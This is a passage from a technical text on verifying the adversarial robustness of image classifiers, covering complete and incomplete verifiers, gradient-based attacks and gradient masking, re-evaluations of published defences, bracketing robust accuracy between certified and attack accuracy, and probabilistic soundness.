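Complete verifiers can differ widely in how often they time out. Wang and colleagues compared a dozen on 100 properties of a network that classifies small colour photographs, with a limit of one hour per property, and the timeout rates ranged from 3% to 68%. Knowing that the verifiers were complete would not have helped a user choose among them. Differences in hardware may account for part of the gap, because some of the figures came from earlier publications.

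An incomplete method can succeed where a complete one runs out of time. On one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier reached its 1,200-second limit on 372 images for which an earlier incomplete verifier had proved robustness. The network's training had favoured the incomplete method.

If a verifier stops at any point before it reaches an answer, the lowest of its bounds on the remaining cases is still a sound lower bound for the whole region, and more splits tend to raise it. Wang and colleagues use β-CROWN this way, as an incomplete verifier. On one digit classifier, it proved robustness for 70.5% of the test images, in about 21 seconds each, while CROWN without splitting proved it for 1%. Each of these proofs is as strong as one from a run with no time limit.

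### Sigmoid and attention layers

Splitting works for ReLU networks because it produces linear problems after finitely many steps. The same is true of other piecewise-linear operations, such as taking the maximum of several values. But a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is curved, and no finite number of splits of its input range makes the pieces straight. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, have the same problem because they multiply quantities that each depend on the input, and they usually also use exponentials.

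A verifier can still be complete for such networks in the sense used here. If a continuous margin is above 0 throughout a closed, bounded region, its minimum is above 0. If the verifier keeps dividing the region and its bounds approach the exact values as the pieces shrink, every piece will eventually have a lower bound above 0, and the verifier will return "holds". If the minimum is below 0, testing points on an ever finer grid will eventually find a counterexample. But if the minimum is exactly 0, the search may never end, because the bounds can stay below 0 while the margin at every tested point stays above it. Such a verifier meets the definition based on "holds" verdicts but not Tjeng and colleagues' stricter one.

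This kind of completeness has little practical value for large inputs. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit once produces about 10^236 pieces. α,β-CROWN uses a version of branch and bound that splits the ranges of values inside the network instead of the pixel ranges. This can tighten the bounds for sigmoids and attention.

Developers often restrict their completeness claims to certain kinds of network. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, PyRAT's developers describe it as complete for ReLU-based networks "given enough time", although it also accepts sigmoid and softmax layers. The 2026 competition included vision transformers and networks with sigmoids. PyRAT's soundness claim still applies when it returns "holds" for one of these, but if it returns "unknown",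 its completeness claim does not imply that a longer run would settle the question.

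## Attack-based evidence: what a failed search for counterexamples shows

When an attack finds no counterexample, either the property is true or the search was too weak, and we can't tell which from the result alone. Many published claims of robustness rest on failed searches, and stronger searches have since disproved a good number of them. Papers on attacks call a counterexample an "adversarial example", and a method for making a network robust a "defence".

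### Following the gradient

Most attacks choose their inputs with the help of the gradient, which gives the rate at which an output changes as each input coordinate changes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that rises as the network gets closer to a wrong answer, such as the negative of the margin. The attack then works as follows:

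1. Start at the test input or at a random point in the region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, up or down.
4. If the step leaves the region, return to the nearest point inside it.
5. Repeat, often hundreds of times, and perhaps start again elsewhere.

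A successful attack is conclusive once someone replays the input and confirms that it lies in the region and that the network gets it wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct earlier results because they had not done this check. Their program ran several attacks in a row and measured each attack's change from the previous attack's output, so the total change could be ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, who had co-proposed the defence, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its final inputs to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original defence.

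When an attack finds no counterexample, there is no equivalent way to check that none exists. Attack accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the attacks, is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

### When the gradient leads nowhere

Network B's margin is flat up to x = 0.98, so its gradient at the test input, x = 0, is zero. PGD therefore stays at x = 0 no matter how many steps it runs.

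A random restart has a 0.02/2, or 1%, chance of landing on the slope between 0.98 and 1, where the gradient leads straight to the counterexample at x = 1. A hundred random restarts still have about a 37% chance of all missing the slope, and it takes 459 to bring that chance below 1%.

This calculation requires knowing how wide the slope is. Suppose network B's ReLU switched on at 0.9998 instead of 0.98, with a coefficient of −10,000 instead of −100. The margin at x = 1 would still be −1, but 459 random starts would have less than a 5% chance of finding the slope. An evaluator who sees only 459 failures cannot tell this network from network A, which has no counterexample.

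Researchers call this problem gradient masking, which means that counterexamples exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Sometimes the cause is the attacker's choice of loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the computed gradient is zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing its answers.

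*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a network that correctly classified 81.30% of the unaltered test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A gradient attack using cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough to make a cross-entropy attack much more effective.

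Masking can also come from the network's design. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking even in networks whose components all have well-defined gradients.

### Re-evaluations in 2018 and 2020

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. The defences' designers claimed, without proof, that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

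Athalye and colleagues chose each attack according to how the defence obscured its gradients. Some defences included operations such as rounding, which have no useful gradient. For these, they ran the network unchanged but substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences altered the input at random, which made the gradient from a single run misleading, so the attack averaged it over many runs. The same image could also get different answers on different runs, but in two cases the attack worked even when success required a wrong answer on all ten of ten runs.

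One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its proposers combined it with adversarial training, which means training on counterexamples found by an attack, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The original paper's results already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure, because counterexamples made for a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%. An attack that used none of the defended network's gradients had therefore beaten one that did.

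The two defences that kept their claimed accuracy both used forms of adversarial training.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gave guidelines for such tests. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They tested thirteen recent defences from major conferences and defeated all of them using only known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

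Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. It does show that researchers' failure to break their own defence with an adaptive attack was weak evidence of robustness, even when they knew about gradient masking. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

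### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack automatically runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that rescaling the network's scores doesn't change. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradient.

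AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published networks. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Using a variety of attacks mattered a great deal, since one network kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under the other version. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

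It became the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks. The main table uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so each colour value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. In April 2026 the top network, from 2024, had an attack accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 93.68% on unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. In July, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 defended networks in the table, none published after 2024.

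RobustBench also gives a "best known" accuracy, which includes results from other attacks. The second-placed network on CIFAR-10 had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an adapted attack reduced this to 73.10%. The same method is second on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version, after its accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. Another network further down the CIFAR-10 table dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%.

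k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, is a more extreme case. Its proposers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. One of AutoAttack's four attacks found no counterexamples, but another, Square Attack, cut accuracy to 20.44% on its own. All four together cut it to 18.50%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 starts helped lower the best known figure to 7.40%.

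Attack-based evidence is still useful. An attack only has to run the network and, usually, compute gradients, so it can test networks that are too large for a verifier to reach a result. It also tests the program that will actually run, including its rounding. If the attack's settings are fixed, anyone can repeat the test and compare networks under the same conditions.

Some results have also lasted. A network from the 2018 paper that established PGD-based adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 47.04%. AutoAttack lowered this to 44.04% in 2020, and no known attack had lowered it further by April 2026. Other attacks have reduced accuracy to more than one point below the AutoAttack result for only four of the 98 defended networks in the CIFAR-10 table. This is encouraging, though a network will also show no gap if nobody has tried a stronger attack on it.

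The agreement may partly reflect which networks RobustBench accepts. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, entries are limited to networks that generally have nonzero gradients, use no randomness and don't solve an optimization problem for each input, and under these restrictions a standard test is mostly accurate without adaptive attacks. AutoAttack's record on RobustBench is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on defences outside those limits.

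### Re-evaluations since 2024

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is one such defence. It adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions, then combines predictions from different layers of the network. The paper that proposed it reported accuracy under attack of up to 72% on CIFAR-10. Using the public code, which produces a somewhat weaker version, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues measured 62% under AutoAttack and 11% under their own attacks. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 48% and 14%.

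They reached this result in stages. Plain PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54%. The rule for combining the layers' predictions was masking the gradient, so they replaced it with a simple average, attacked that version and tried the resulting inputs on the real defence, which lowered accuracy to 33%. Averaging the gradient over random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more draws and a different loss produced the remaining drop. The tests used only 100 images, but sampling error cannot explain a drop of this size.

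The table compares reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 with later results, all at a limit of about 8/255. For "ensemble everything everywhere", it uses the AutoAttack result on the public version.

| Defence | Reported | After stronger attacks | Source of the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
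| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.35% | Croce and Hein |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 7.40% | RobustBench |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 62% | 11% | Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues |

Diffusion purification is harder to evaluate. It adds noise to an image, removes the noise with an image-generating model and then classifies the result. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the originally claimed robust accuracy of DiffPure, the best-known version, as 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Exact gradients take a lot of computation because the image passes through the model many times, and *NADD* (2026) warns that a common way of approximating them can overstate robust accuracy. *ADBM* (2024) argues that earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure were insufficient and uses exact gradients averaged over many random draws.

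*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the quality of an attack's gradients matters. An attack that used approximate gradients and little compute left one purification defence with 69% accuracy, while the attack in that defence's own paper had left it with 42.15%, despite being allowed only half as much change to each image. *Keep It Real* also describes a successful attack on a weaker version of the defence with nine denoising steps, which took two days on two data-centre GPUs. Of 64 images that the defence had classified correctly, an average of 28.1% were still classified correctly after the attack.

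These computing demands lead evaluators to use small samples. *ADBM* and *NADD* both use 512 test images, so sampling error alone could easily put a measured accuracy near 50% four points away from the figure for the full test set. The attack may also have been too weak.

Defences for language models have the same weakness, since the failure of the attacks that somebody tried does not rule out a better one.

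### Testing the attack

If the value of a failed attack depends on the quality of the search, evaluators need some way to measure that quality. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the gradients works better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples that the gradient attack misses.
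- Raising the limit on the change doesn't raise the success rate.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit, although some permitted input must then get a different answer.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read voting ballots, found that one attack still left 16% accuracy with no effective limit on how much it could change the input. Accuracy should have fallen to 0%, so the attack was missing counterexamples that existed.

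Network B shows the random-sampling sign of gradient masking, since a thousand random inputs would include a counterexample with over 99% probability, while PGD from x = 0 finds none. But if a network had ten inputs and each had to fall in an equally narrow range, random sampling would almost never succeed either, and the sign would disappear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that gradients were not masked. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring the degree of masking instead.

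*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates some of this work with six checks on the attack itself. One looks for missing or zero gradients, and another for attacks that were still improving when they stopped. Two of the checks would flag PGD on network B, one because the gradient at x = 0 is zero and the other because the attack would fail even with no limit on x. A third flags a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries. The code returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had been a counterexample. Fixing the problems that the checks revealed lowered the measured robust accuracy of one defence from 95% to 1% and of another from 77% to 1%.

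The checks can also flag a network for which no stronger attack has been found. They flagged all six of the more recent defended networks that Pintor and colleagues examined. One of these had a robust accuracy of 59.53% under AutoAttack, and RobustBench listed no lower figure for it in April 2026. Either the warning was false or a stronger attack exists that nobody has found yet.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test the attack on a network that is known to have counterexamples. They keep every layer of the defended network except the last. For each test image, they train a new last layer to assign one class to the image and to random points well inside the region, and another class to a point on the region's edge. If the new layer classifies the image and all of these points correctly, the edge point is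 a counterexample by construction. An attack passes if it finds a counterexample for at least 95% of the images.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test. One found a counterexample only 4% of the time because its code let parts of the network change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and added more attack steps, the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The two evaluations that passed also had flaws. In one, the attack tried to move the network away from its original prediction rather than from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. In the other, the planted counterexamples were so easy to find that random sampling found more than three quarters of them.

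None of these methods turns a failed attack into a bound. Pintor and colleagues say that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator fires, and Zimmermann and colleagues call their test a necessary condition. An attack that finds 95% of planted counterexamples may miss more than 5% of real ones, because the real ones may be harder to find. Zhou and colleagues have trained networks with planted counterexamples that strong attacks miss.

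A small change to network B shows how much the two rates can differ. Suppose its last layer also receives x but gives it a weight of 0, so the margin is unchanged. The new last layer in Zimmermann and colleagues' test can use x to separate the edge of the region from the inside. The attack then has a gradient to follow from x = 0, and it reaches the planted counterexample. With the original last layer, the gradient at x = 0 is still zero, so the same attack could find every planted counterexample and miss the real one every time.

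## Bracketing true robust accuracy between proofs and attacks

A network's true robust accuracy must lie in the range, or bracket, between the accuracy certified by proofs and the accuracy measured under attack. Li and colleagues describe certified accuracy as an underestimate of the true value and accuracy under attack as an overestimate.

### Deriving the inequality

Take one network, one list of test inputs, one norm and one radius. For each test input, write down three numbers, each 0 or 1:

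- c is 1 if a sound verifier proved that the network gives the correct class throughout the region.
- r is 1 if the network really does give the correct class throughout the region.
- a is 1 if the network classifies the original input correctly and no attack found a counterexample.

If c is 1, then r is 1 because the verifier is sound, so c ≤ r. If r is 1, there is no counterexample to find, so a is 1 and r ≤ a. Averaging over the test inputs gives

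certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

The bracket is valid even if the verifier is incomplete and the attack is weak. Before either is run, it stretches from 0% to the network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. Each proof raises the lower end, and each confirmed counterexample lowers the upper end. The width is the share of inputs that have neither. If any input has both, either the verifier is unsound or the counterexample is invalid.

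### Figures that do not form a bracket

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained networks with eight methods under the same conditions and measured each network's certified accuracy and attack accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a network trained with MTL-IBP, which combines interval bounds with attacks, had a certified accuracy of 64.41% and an attack accuracy of 67.69%, so its robust accuracy lies between the two. A network trained on PGD counterexamples had an attack accuracy of 72.41%, and its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to that figure. The 64.41% lower bound and the 72.41% upper bound can't be combined into one bracket because they apply to different networks. The PGD-trained network could be more robust than the MTL-IBP network or far less robust.

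We can still rank two networks by true robust accuracy if one's certified accuracy exceeds the other's attack accuracy. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a network trained with TAPS, another method that combines interval bounds with attacks, had a certified accuracy of 93.95%, while the PGD-trained network had an attack accuracy of 93.83%. The TAPS network is therefore robust on at least 12 more of the 10,000 test images.

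The derivation also fails if the two figures cover different test inputs. If someone verifies 500 images and attacks all 10,000, the 500 may be easier than the rest, and the certified figure can then exceed the robust accuracy on the full set. Deliberate selection is a bigger problem. One benchmark in the 2026 competition has 60 properties, ten for each of six networks. Its proposer chose them by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, and it had timed out on three of each ten. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 (45%) in the competition, but that percentage does not estimate the certified accuracy of any of the six networks.

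When the proofs and the attack use different radii, the inequality is guaranteed only if the attack's region lies inside the verifier's. A network that gives the right class throughout a region also does so throughout any smaller region inside it, so certified accuracy at 8/255 is a valid lower bound on robust accuracy at 2/255. If the proofs cover 2/255 and the attack was allowed 8/255, the two results may not bracket robust accuracy at either radius.

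The same rule applies to norms. The ℓ2 region lies inside the ℓ∞ region of the same radius, so a proof for ℓ∞ also rules out ℓ2 attacks, but a proof for ℓ2 does not rule out all ℓ∞ attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the corners of its ℓ∞ region are √3072 ≈ 55 times as far from the image, in straight-line distance, as the edge of its ℓ2 region.

### Six networks from the 2026 competition

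Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained the six networks behind that benchmark with MTL-IBP. The 60,000 α,β-CROWN runs described earlier, with a 1,000-second limit, covered 10,000 test images for each network. Ladner and colleagues report each network's clean accuracy, certified accuracy and number of timeouts, but no separate attack accuracy.

The upper end of the bracket is the certified accuracy plus the percentage of images that timed out, if both are measured over the same images and α,β-CROWN answered "violated" for every other image. Both appear to be measured over the whole test set. The competition report lists 658 timeouts as 6.58%, so the denominator is all 10,000 images, including those the network misclassifies. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also define certified accuracy as a share of the whole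 test set. A misclassified image violates the property, since the unaltered image is itself a counterexample. Runs that ended without an answer for another reason, such as running out of memory, would raise the upper end, but the report mentions none.

For the seven-layer convolutional network (CNN-7) on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this gives 6,604 images with a proof and 658 unresolved. Of the other 2,738, the network misclassifies 1,646 without any attack. The remaining 1,092 are correctly classified images with a counterexample, assuming that none of the timeouts were on misclassified images. Kaulen divided by all the images, so the 6,604 proofs came to 66.04%. Dividing by only the correctly classified images would have given 79.05%.

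| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Timeouts | Bracket for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | [66.04%, 72.62%] |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | [60.28%, 74.61%] |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | [35.49%, 36.83%] |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | [34.60%, 35.92%] |
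| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | [27.81%, 30.17%] |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | [28.35%, 32.36%] |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points lower than the other network's, but its bracket contains the other's entire bracket. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be up to 8.57 points higher or up to 12.34 points lower, and the certified scores alone don't show which network is more robust. If the same share of timed-out inputs is robust for both networks, the wide network is more robust when that share is above about 74% (5.76/7.75), because its timeout rate is 7.75 points higher.

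The other two pairs overlap as well. At 8/255 the overlap is only 0.43 points, so the wide network could be at most 0.43 points more robust than the ordinary one, but up to 2.23 points less robust. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the wide network has the higher certified accuracy, but the ordinary one could still be up to 1.82 points more robust.

### Exact values for digit classifiers

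When a complete verifier finishes on every test image, the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy meet. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues achieved this for five digit classifiers whose robust accuracy earlier work had only bounded. Four were small convolutional networks with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to be certifiable at different ℓ∞ radii. The fifth was a fully connected network with 400 ReLUs, trained on PGD counterexamples. Checking all 10,000 test images took about ten hours on eight processors. The table converts the networks' error rates to accuracies.

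| Network and radius | Earlier certified accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| Convolutional, 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| Convolutional, 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| Convolutional, 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |
| Fully connected, 0.1 | 84.59% | 90.26% | 90.97% |

For the first network, the certified figure was 1.44 points below the true robust accuracy and the attack figure was 0.27 points above it. The attack figure was closer in all five cases, but at a radius of 0.4 it was still 9.76 points too high, while the certified figure was 13.51 points too low.

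Between 58% and 89% of the images that the older brackets left unresolved turned out to be robust, depending on the network. The 74% break-even point for the two CIFAR-10 networks falls inside this range, so the range can't show which of them is more robust. It is also only a loose guide, because α,β-CROWN is far stronger than the older verifiers and may leave different kinds of images unresolved.

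To see which counterexamples PGD missed, Tjeng and colleagues also compared its success on each image with the smallest change that causes an error. PGD from one random start almost always succeeded when a small change was enough, but its success rate fell sharply as the required change approached the permitted limit. They attribute the drop to fewer starting points leading to a counterexample. They note that someone could train a network to have many counterexamples just inside the limit, which would make it look robust under PGD.

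### What makes a bracket wide

Loose bounds are one cause of the gap between proofs and attacks. On small digit classifiers trained without robust training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest error. In the 2026 benchmark of 60 properties, the tools differed much more in proofs than in counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and the basic tool SuperSimple each found 11 counterexamples but proved 27, 22 and 0 properties, respectively.

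The choice of solver also affects the width of the bracket. Tjeng and colleagues ran their method on the first network in the table with three different solvers. The commercial solver Gurobi gave the exact value, 95.62%. The open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK ran out of time on some images and gave brackets of [95.18%, 95.70%] and [92.70%, 96.50%], respectively. Comparing only the certified figures would show a difference of almost three points that came entirely from the solver.

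Evaluators can narrow a bracket by pooling results, since a proof from any sound verifier counts. For a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier bracketed true robust accuracy between 69.19% and 85.64%. An older incomplete verifier had certified fewer images, 65.23%, but these included 372 that Tjeng and colleagues' verifier had not. Adding those 372 raises the lower end of the bracket to 72.91%.

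Modifying a network can also make it easier to verify without making it more robust. Tjeng and colleagues took this same classifier, set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero, and rescaled the rest. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 95.82% to 95.78%. Certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%, because the share of timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The upper bound dropped slightly, from 85.64% to 84.97%. The new bracket lies within the old one, so true robust accuracy could have fallen slightly even though certified accuracy rose by more than 12 points.

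Weak attacks miss counterexamples, which leaves the upper bound on robust accuracy too loose. Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack for networks trained only on counterexamples. For networks trained to be certifiable, they combined PGD with the counterexample search of their complete verifier, MN-BaB, because the combination was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on those networks.

Training usually has the largest effect. The table lists networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in order of clean accuracy. IBP trains with interval bounds, and SABR applies them only to a small box around a point that an attack has found. For comparison, ordinary training of the seven-layer architecture gave 91.27% clean accuracy.

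| Network | Clean | Certified | Upper end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Mao and colleagues | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 |
| SABR, Mao and colleagues | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95 |
| MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 competition | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% | 6.58 |
| MTL-IBP, wide, 2026 competition | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% | 14.33 |
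| PGD, Mao and colleagues | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% | about 72 |

The width grows with clean accuracy all the way down the table. The two groups of researchers used different verifiers, so their widths are not strictly comparable, but the trend also appears within each group's results.

MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted sum of two losses, one computed from interval bounds and the other from attacks. More weight on the interval loss keeps the bounds tight but restricts what the network can learn. With no weight on it, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. Mao and colleagues found that reducing this restriction improves both clean and certified accuracy at first, but past a certain point clean accuracy keeps rising while certified accuracy falls steeply.

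The number of unstable ReLUs, on which complete verifiers may have to split, changes in the same direction. Mao and colleagues bracketed this number too, using samples for a lower bound and interval arithmetic for an upper bound. The bounds were 0.97% and 1.26% of ReLUs for the IBP network, and 1.53% and 3.42% for the MTL-IBP network.

The drop in clean accuracy depends on the task. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, TAPS reached 99.16% clean accuracy, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training, with a bracket of [98.52%, 98.58%]. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the MTL-IBP network's bracket was also narrow, [35.41%, 36.02%], but its clean accuracy was only 54.28%.

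Clean accuracy and certified accuracy conflict, so a single pair of figures is little basis for judging a training method. Kaulen and colleagues searched each method's settings automatically and kept those where they found no way to raise one accuracy without lowering the other. Many methods did better than in their original papers, which suggests that earlier researchers had not tuned them enough. The advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank, especially at larger radii. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified accuracy.

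### From the test set to new inputs

The brackets so far describe particular test images. Most readers want to know how the network will do on new images of the same kind, which adds a second uncertainty. If the test images are independent random draws from that population, a standard approximate 95% interval for a measured share p on n images is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the CNN-7 at 2/255, both ends of the bracket have sampling error. A cautious range for robust accuracy on the population therefore runs from the lower limit of the interval around the certified accuracy to the upper limit of the interval around the bracket's upper end. The table gives this range for the actual 10,000 images and for a hypothetical test of 500 images with the same proportions.

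| Test images | Certified, 66.04% | Upper end, 72.62% | Range for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ± 0.93 points | ± 0.87 points | 65.11% to 73.49% |
| 500 | ± 4.15 points | ± 3.91 points | 61.89% to 76.53% |

With 10,000 images, sampling error widens the bracket from 6.58 to 8.38 points. With 500, it more than doubles the width, to 14.64 points.

More verification time could greatly narrow the range for the wide CNN-7 at 2/255, which has 14.33 points of timeouts and a sampling error of about one point. At 8/255, the CNN-7 has only 1.34 points of timeouts, less than the full width of its sampling interval. Resolving them all would still leave almost two points of uncertainty about new images, and reducing that requires more test images.

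Sampling error does not weaken any individual proof. Each of the 6,604 proofs for the CNN-7 holds if the verifier is sound, and the 5% chance of error applies only to generalizing from these images to the population. Randomized smoothing certificates add a separate chance of error, because each holds only with high probability.

The formula is unreliable for very small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. The "about 0%" for the PGD-trained network comes from ten images, none of which MN-BaB could certify within 1,000 seconds each. The formula would give an interval of 0% ± 0, which wrongly implies that there is no sampling error. Even if MN-BaB could certify 26% of all test images within that limit, it would fail on all ten images in about 5% of random samples. Zero is still a valid lower end for the bracket, but ten failures are weak evidence that the verifier would fail on nearly every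 image.

The interval also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network. Mao and colleagues adjusted one training setting until accuracy on the training and validation sets roughly matched. They also measured certified accuracy on the validation set, which they describe as standard in the field. Choosing settings this way can make a network look slightly better than it will be on new images, and the formula does not correct for this.

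## Probabilistic soundness: a stated limit on the chance of a false certificate

A verifier can also use random sampling in its own method, so an unlucky sample may lead it to return "holds" for a false property. The verifier is probabilistically sound at level α if, for every network and every false property, it returns "holds" with probability at most α. This probability is over the verifier's random draws, with the network, region and property fixed.

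A verifier that is probabilistically sound at α = 0.05 certifies a false property with probability at most 5%, which does not imply that a certified property holds with 95% probability. For example, a program that ignores the network and prints "holds" in a random 5% of its runs and "unknown" in the rest meets this limit, but its certificates carry no information about the network.

Even a useful verifier can issue many false certificates if most of the properties it checks are false. Suppose it checks 1,000 properties at α = 0.01, and only ten are true. If it certifies all ten, it may also certify about ten of the 990 false ones, so about half of its certificates would be wrong. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) similarly warns that confidence intervals limit how often the method fails but guarantee nothing about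 an individual result once it has been computed.

### The failing share and the chance of error

Suppose a verifier draws 100 inputs uniformly from the region and returns "holds" if none of them violates robustness. On network B, each draw has a 0.5% chance of hitting the failing stretch, so all 100 miss it with probability 0.995^100, or about 61%. This probability approaches 100% as the failing stretch narrows, so for any fixed number of samples, no α below 1 bounds the chance of a false certificate on every network.

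Sampling verifiers therefore usually check a weaker property, that at most a fraction θ of the region fails. The probability that their random draws lead to a wrong answer is at most α. "99% robust" could mean that θ is 1% or that α is 1%.

Testing network B on 100 samples without a failure gives 95% confidence (α = 5%) that at most θ = 2.95% of the region fails. This statement is true even though the robustness property does not hold for network B.

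Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of verification in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*. Formal verification shows that no permitted input fails. What they call probabilistic verification shows that at most a given share of inputs fails. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) verification shows that this limit holds with a stated confidence.

The symbols vary from paper to paper, so a reader who sees "α = 0.001" has to check whether it is the failing share or the chance of error. Liu and colleagues write α for the failing share and β for the chance of error. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses ε and δ instead.

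### From a sample to a bound

If a share p of the region fails, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n. This equals α when

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

A verifier that finds no failures can report this value as its upper bound. The bound is false only if the true share is larger, in which case the chance of finding no failures was below α. For n = 100 and α = 0.05, the formula gives 2.95%.

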